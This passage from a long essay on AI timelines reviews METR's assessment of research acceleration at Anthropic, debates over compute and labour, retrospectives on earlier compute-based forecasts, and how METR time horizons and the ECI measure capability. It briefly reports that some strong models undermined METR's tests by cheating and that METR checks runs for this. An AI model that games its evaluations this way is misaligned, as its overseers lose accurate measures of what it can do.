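| ρ = −0.5 | 1.42× | 2.6× | 4.9× |
| ρ = −1 | 1.38× | 2.0× | 2.2× |

The three rows are almost the same when labour doubles but completely different when it is unlimited. A laboratory that has seen only a small speed-up from AI therefore can't tell whether it is approaching a ceiling.

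Another problem is that some experiments have to be large. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a change that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. A million AI researchers might have overlooked it if they could run only small experiments.

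### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, forecasters had little evidence from inside a leading laboratory about how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data and staff for an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though companies give it free use of their models.

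METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3-fold or threefold.

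The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the data from released models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend.

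METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The deletions include METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Published scores support the doubling, but the 80% is the judgement of researchers who saw the data, and METR itself called it substantially uncertain.

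If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and from better methods. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so methods had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the total. She allows a range of two to three.
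2. Better methods come from labour and R&D compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the laboratory needs ever more labour to maintain its new pace. After several months of this, the required speed-up might be about tenfold.

She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. With a tenfold speed-up, each researcher does ten days' work in one day. A team of ten people at normal speed would get less done in that day, because they would have to coordinate.

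Self-reports are weak evidence, and until recently the gains they described were much lower than twelvefold. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff suggested that Mythos had made them four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought a true fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely. He defined this strictly, as Anthropic finding AI as useful as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI.

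A controlled experiment is more reliable but so far covers much less. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows that a better model can save researchers a lot of time on a task with an easily measured result. But the experiment compared only two models on one such task, so it can't confirm a tenfold gain across everything a researcher does.

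### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Tadepalli accepts METR's figures but thinks AI deserves less than half the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not faster growth in *R&D* compute. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and the company has good reason to give them three times as much compute for experiments. Progress then becomes 3<sup>0.55</sup> × 3<sup>0.45</sup> = 3 times as fast, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% and R&D compute 36%, leaving 20% for other causes.

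METR's interviews offer some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, quotes one researcher as limited only by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. It also gives Tadepalli's main caveat, which is that the calculation assumes extra compute always costs the same, whereas a laboratory may have to take it from training or from paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI deserves more of the credit. But AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

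Nobody has published how much R&D compute Anthropic added. Its total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but steady growth can't explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's argument works only if R&D compute grew faster after October 2025 than before, and he infers that it did from what a sensible company would do.

The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so METR could be right to credit AI with 80%. But a software-only explosion depends on what AI labour achieves when compute can't grow with it. Tadepalli's point matters there, because a threefold gain in labour with fixed compute speeds up progress only 1.8-fold. His account also weakens Cotra's argument for a tenfold gain in labour.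 If R&D compute rose in step with labour, the initial speed-up in methods would have required only a 2.5- to threefold gain in each.

If nostalgebraist is right that the break was Anthropic's late gain from reinforcement learning, the acceleration should look smaller when the analysis includes other companies' models, because their progress had already sped up in 2024. METR's drop from 1.9 to 1.4 fits this prediction, though it also fits METR's own explanations. The faster pace should also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* similarly forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the total.

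Mythos may have caused part of the break by being larger. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. A laboratory that makes an unusually large increase in training compute gets some of its future progress early and can't repeat the increase every few months. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data in METR's graph quite well.

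These explanations can all be partly true. METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026, and METR agrees that other factors helped to start it a year earlier. Late reinforcement learning and a larger model could account for much of the rise up to the spring of 2026, and AI labour for more of it since. The public data cover too short a period to separate these causes. But if progress stays well above the old rate through 2027 with no further jump in model size, it would be hard to explain without AI labour.

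### Shorter timelines or a likelier explosion

Forecasters who accept METR's findings still disagree about what follows from them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from them that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated within a few years. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November, every forecaster in the group expected one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

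Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, which he thinks the findings strongly support. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after that, with hardware fixed. He thinks they support this only moderately, because it depends on every stage of a loop:

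- **From better models to more research labour.** Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and research labour rose by much more than Davidson would have expected from that. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster. This counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. It does not test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
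- **From more effort to better models.** Some of the recent progress probably came from new methods such as reinforcement learning, which made research more productive for a time. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should give this stage more of the credit.

On 12 November, Davidson wrote that the findings ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Within a week, he had revised this to say only that they count against the most extreme ones. Tadepalli's argument, published ten days later, supports the change. In the table of ceilings, labour alone can't make progress more than 2.2 times as fast when ρ = −1. A 2.5-fold speed-up in methods would therefore rule out that row, but only if R&D compute had grown no faster than before.

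He concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but might still not happen. In his first version, he estimated that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion. Applied to his 2023 model, tripling the speed would cut a six-year crossing to two years, so takeoff could be fast even if p is less than q.

The case for shorter timelines is therefore stronger than the case for an explosion. Full automation could come soon if AI keeps taking over research tasks at its recent rate, and METR's assessment and the uplift experiment both provide direct evidence about that rate. An explosion also requires the loop to stay strong after R&D compute stops growing, and that compute has not yet stopped growing at any laboratory.

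Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. Davidson wants them to publish how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's training compute, which would give a value of r that excludes the effect of scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates its compute. If those figures separate R&D compute from training compute and go back to 2025, they would show whether experiments had expanded as fast as Tadepalli supposes.

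## How earlier compute-based forecasts turned out

No developer has built an AGI, so most forecasts of its date can't be judged yet. Their inputs are easier to check, because researchers have measured chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic efficiency for many of the years the forecasts covered.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec was too cautious about hardware. In *Mind Children* he expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform 10 trillion operations a second by 2030. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, passed that speed in 2017 and cost $699. His 1999 article estimated the brain's speed at 100 trillion instructions a second and predicted that personal computers would match it by 2029 or 2039. Nvidia's RTX 4090 came close in 2022, with 83 trillion operations a second for $1,599. Graphics cards reach their peak speed only on work that can be split into many parallel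 parts, as neural networks can.

Kurzweil was too optimistic in expecting $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second around 2023. The RTX 4090, which cost roughly $1,000 in 2005 dollars, reached about 1/120 of that speed at ordinary precision, or about 1/15 at the 8-bit precision that many AI models can use. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the hardware he predicted will arrive seven to twelve years late.

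These errors mattered little, because Moravec and Kurzweil were both wrong to tie AI to the price of a personal computer. Laboratories bought tens of thousands of chips and ran them for months. A single H100 is ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain, and ten of them match Kurzweil's estimate. Developers have had such machines for years without building an AGI, so matching the brain's speed was not enough. The test Moravec set in 1999 was whether there are particular skills that machines with this much power can't master. His forecast has not quite failed that test, because the list of such skills keeps getting shorter.

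Their ideas about software did worse. Kurzweil thought engineers would copy the brain's methods from detailed scans, but today's leading models came from training networks on huge amounts of text. Moravec thought machines would gain abilities in the order that animals did, yet AI learned to write programs and solve hard mathematics problems before any robot could reliably tidy a house. Kurzweil's 2029 and Moravec's 2040 may still turn out to be good guesses, though they would be right largely by luck.

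### The biological anchors report

Cotra, by contrast, had a sound picture of how AI would progress, but her date now looks far too late. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of her premises held. AI improved as developers used more effective compute, the improvement was regular enough to measure, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced large neural networks. Alexander says forecasts now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. The case against the 2050s still rests on newer forecasts, because transformative AI has not yet arrived.

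Alexander blames the gap mainly on algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of six image-recognition models. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Even without her adjustment, the study implied progress of only 68% a year. Alexander attributes this low figure to the choice of target, because matching AlexNet had become easy and left few savings to find, while methods improve faster on harder tasks.

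Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and AGI at about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. To show how much each input mattered, the table gives a rough calculation of how long closing that gap would take, using Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025 and the measured rates that Alexander cites (3.6-fold a year for physical compute and threefold a year for methods).

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, per year | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
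|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5× | 31 | 2051 |
| Cotra's, with methods corrected | 5.6× | 16 | 2036 |
| Cotra's, with physical compute corrected | 4.8× | 18 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the methods alone removes 15 of the 19 years, which supports Alexander. But correcting physical compute alone removes 13, so he is a little generous when he calls her close on spending and hardware prices. She was close for the first five years, when she expected budgets to rise quickly to $1 billion. After 2025 she expected them to double only every two years, and so far they have grown much faster. The last row also assumes 12 years of growth at recent rates, which funding and chip production may not allow.

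Cotra's errors here were in the curves, and her most disputed premise, the threshold, remains untested. Alexander finds that dropping all the anchors except the central one barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out. He also thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but nobody can check that impression until someone builds an AGI.

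Some critics noticed early that the forecast for algorithms was weak. nostalgebraist mainly objected that the whole model depended on hardware continuing to get cheaper, but also pointed out that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper on image classifiers. With two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Like Barnett, he thought her model was too confident because it used single best guesses. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

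### Was the answer written first?

One reader of the retrospective suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader noted that Cotra's 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to thinking and conversation, not to events. But the reader conceded that she published the update before ChatGPT, which shifted opinion far more.

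Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into the details. He said Cotra had essentially one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose another number, and most of her other inputs were about right. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update changed about five things, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start.

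The reader admitted that the suspicion is very hard to disprove. Alexander is right that the biggest error has an innocent explanation, but we can't rule out the less innocent one when the model has this many adjustable inputs. That is a reason to prefer inputs that someone else has measured.

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a problem that another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had found and earlier reviewers seem to have missed. To estimate how much less efficient AI would be than the brain, Cotra compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. By Schneider-Joseph's account, this put AI about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind, give or take one, though her central calculation used a factor of ten. But most of these comparisons contain no information about the AI methods of 2020, so they would have given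 nearly the same answer in 2000 and would again in 2040.

If so, Cotra had no good reason to treat the result as the requirement for 2020 in particular. The choice of year matters more the faster methods improve. If they improve by 30% a year, moving the starting point by 20 years changes the compute requirement about 190-fold. At 200% a year, it changes the requirement by a factor of 3.5 billion. Alexander raised the point as a question for people who know the report better than he does, so it is still an open objection. Better data on compute growth would not resolve it, because it concerns a premise.

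### What the tournament forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast a range of global risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, and the rest were experts on various risks. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the forecasts with Cotra's inputs. About 30 superforecasters answered each of these questions. The last column below adds more recent estimates.

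| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years, later longer | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 21 months |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months, for pretraining |

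The comparison is rough. Both sets of forecasts run for decades, and the recent pace of spending can't last that long. The superforecasters were also predicting retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, and the tournament's question on methods covered only image recognition. But the superforecasters' spending forecast was clearly too low. Epoch AI's estimates showed by 2023 that a training run had already cost more than they expected by the end of 2024. Cotra's figure was about 2.5 times too high, while the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of more than ten, although they made it two years later and for an earlier date.

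Their reasons help explain the miss. Participants who gave low figures argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting costs, and that spending could not keep growing for long. The experts began with much higher figures but lowered them after discussion.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly. The chance that enough compute is available by 2050 drops from 46% to 20%. Their inputs imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they put it below 4%. Either they doubted Cotra's premises as well as her growth rates, or they had not thought the matter through. Hadshar found signs of the latter, since the experts gave a 16% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% by 2070, but only a 10% chance that it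 would do so by 2100.

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had again underestimated AI. Across three language and mathematics benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern in a separate experiment begun in 2021, in which progress on one mathematics benchmark was at the far edge of what forecasters had thought possible.

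Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a program that extended the current trend. This is only limited support for extrapolation, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such a program tends to predict well. Participants' accuracy was also unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks, so it doesn't help us decide whose AGI date to trust.

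### Rerunning Davidson's model

If wrong growth rates caused most of Cotra's error, correcting them in a similar model should make its forecast earlier. John Crox did this in 2025 with Davidson's model of takeoff. In the original version, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year at first, and AI became able to do all economically valuable tasks by about 2040. Crox used Epoch AI's estimates that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and methods were improving threefold, or about 12-fold together, and the date moved to about 2030.

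Growth rates account for only about half of this change, although Alexander presents it as the effect of Epoch's numbers. The growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also lowered the threshold for full automation from the original model's 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>. He estimated that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and embodied about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of effective compute. He then worked upwards from there, using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation would take six orders of magnitude more compute.

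| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios. In the aggressive one, compute growth continues at current rates and full automation arrives in 2026. In the central one, growth slows after 2025 because of the cost of compute, and full automation arrives in 2027–28. In the conservative one, it arrives in 2035. These dates average roughly 2030. The 2026 forecast is almost certainly wrong, since the year is nearly over and AI is far from running the whole economy.

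The new growth rates come from measurements, but Crox called the 2.5% hard to ground in evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The rerun therefore shows that better curves would have brought the forecast forward by five or six years. The rest of the shift comes from replacing one uncertain premise, based on the brain, with another based on how useful AI seemed in 2024.

### The dispute over AI 2027

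The *AI 2027* scenario came with a timeline model. It estimates when a laboratory will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons to a threshold, which one forecaster set at 1.5 months of human work and another at ten years.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked the shape of the curve. The forecasters had started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, doubling every 4.5 months. They gave about 40% to 45% weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

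4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the AI reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years regardless of its starting point. The table is based on a 2,000-hour working year and excludes any help AI gives to research.

| Starting horizon and threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
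|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from an absurd 15 nanoseconds adds more than 13 years under constant doubling, but only eight months under the bending curve. When another critic put that figure into the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. In this version, the date depends largely on the forecasters' assumption about the bend and hardly at all on the measured starting point.

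titotal also showed how little the data could support any particular bend. METR had only 11 points. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted them almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a few months. Run backwards, the model also implied that AI research was two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of its own forecasters had estimated that AI tools made progress only 3% to 30% faster.

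The forecasters replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They acknowledged several errors and paid titotal $500. The implausible history came from a bug in how the program increased AI's contribution to research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program had AI speeding up research 3.06-fold instead of the intended 1.87-fold. After they corrected all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

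But they defended the bend and said they should have given it more weight. By METR's definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve has to turn upwards somewhere. They also argued that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from one year to two should be easier than going from one minute to two. They replied to the objection about nanoseconds that a much lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, which would shift the curve to a later date.

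The first argument is good evidence that the trend bends eventually, but not that it starts bending in 2025. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the implications, he found that the chosen curve was too steep at short horizons. The reply about nanoseconds is also reasonable, but users then have to adjust two inputs together by judgement, which the original model did not do for them.

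In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. The help it saw in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of the year, so AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario's schedule. By November 2026, however, the group judged that this contribution was ahead of the scenario.

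Time horizons have also been doubling faster than every 4.5 months. Greenblatt's figure of about three months, with spending capped, is close to what the bending curve implies for mid-2026. But METR had already measured a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, so a steady trend at that pace fits almost as well. The arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 would not by itself show that the forecasters chose the right curve, because several of the plausible curves titotal collected reach one of the two thresholds by then.

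### Curves and premises

Errors in the curves caused the largest known miss, Cotra's date, and new measurements revealed those errors within about five years. The forecasters had mostly expected growth to slow. Cotra used a rate of algorithmic progress below the measured one, and the superforecasters assumed that training budgets would level off. In both cases, extending the existing trend would have been more accurate so far.

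The premises are harder to judge. Kurzweil's premise about brain scans and Moravec's about the animal ladder have failed, while Cotra's threshold, Crox's 2.5% and the bend in *AI 2027* are still unresolved. More years of data on compute would not settle these three, because they depend on what AI can do with that compute.

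## Measuring abilities directly

A forecaster can test successive models and extend the trend in what they can do, instead of inferring AI's abilities from compute. This requires no theory of the brain and no estimate of training budgets. But the tests may not resemble the work that an AGI would have to do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If METR has no reliable times, it relies on an estimate. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve of this kind:

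p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% reliability and one hour for 80%, which makes β about 0.5. The success rate therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the required reliability changes the horizon a lot. Taken literally, the curve implies a 99% horizon of about five seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

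Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 14-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works unattended for 14 hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every 14-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

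The people METR timed also had little background knowledge of the tasks. A two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### A faster trend and a test that ran out

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By August 2025 the horizon was doubling faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

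In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, but by the new estimates, the horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

Even forecasters who knew the trend well underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative, with ten months of the forecast period remaining.

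She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a person. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that some of the strongest later models undermined the test by cheating.

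The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, the published data can't rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

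*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that just 14 tasks shaped most of the discussion of AI progress in 2025. The tasks' topics are public, so an AI lab could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded with longer, messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that abilities with checkable results are still improving exponentially.

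Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at these tasks too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

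Ratings like these are hard to turn into a trend. A program can check in seconds whether code passes a test, but an expert has to read a proposed evaluation, and experts may disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a serious problem for forecasting takeoff, because choosing what to study is one of the last parts of AI research that people still largely do themselves.

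### One scale from many benchmarks

The ECI is broader than METR's tasks. As Ho and colleagues point out, a benchmark can compare models only while their scores are neither close to zero nor close to perfect, and models pass through that range quickly. The index therefore links many benchmarks together, using a formula from educational testing:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − d)</sup>)

A model of ability θ gets a share p of the questions right on a benchmark of difficulty d, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. In this invented example, a is 1 and the difficulties are 0 and 3:

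| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 27% | 2% |
| Middling | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Strong | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The easy benchmark shows most of the difference between the weak and middling models, and the hard one most of the difference between the middling and strong ones. Even if researchers never ran the weak and strong models on the same benchmark, they can compare the two through the middling model, which they ran on both benchmarks. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

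In an analysis of scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024. Both changes came at about the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the acceleration is real using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to the earlier part of the data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, and repeated this as they added more data.

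On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did better than a single line. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't show its shape.

WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while recent reinforcement learning has focused on different conditions. Epoch might also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data. But the exception fits a worrying pattern, since the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do well.

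### The units problem

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that none of these measures has a proper unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Without equal units, a claim that progress is exponential or has slowed may reflect how the scale was built more than how the models improved.

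The formula behind the index shows how deep this problem goes. Suppose we replace each ability θ with A = e<sup>θ</sup>, and each difficulty d with B = e<sup>d</sup>. When a is 1, the formula becomes

p = A / (A + B)

The two versions predict exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. A model series that improves steadily from 1 to 2 to 3 on the first scale goes from 2.7 to 7.4 to 20 on the second, so the same progress is linear on the first scale and exponential on the second.

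A sudden break is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same amount, so a 90% acceleration stays a 90% acceleration. Lewis's objection therefore does little to weaken the finding if the ECI really broke in April 2024. But some of Epoch's curves allow for a gradual bend, and the choice of scale could have produced much of that. The objection's effect on the later acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is harder to judge, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

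Hours of human work are easier to understand than points on an index, but they may not measure progress evenly either. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller step than going from one-year to two-year tasks, a question titotal and the *AI 2027* forecasters argued about.

### How much AI speeds people up

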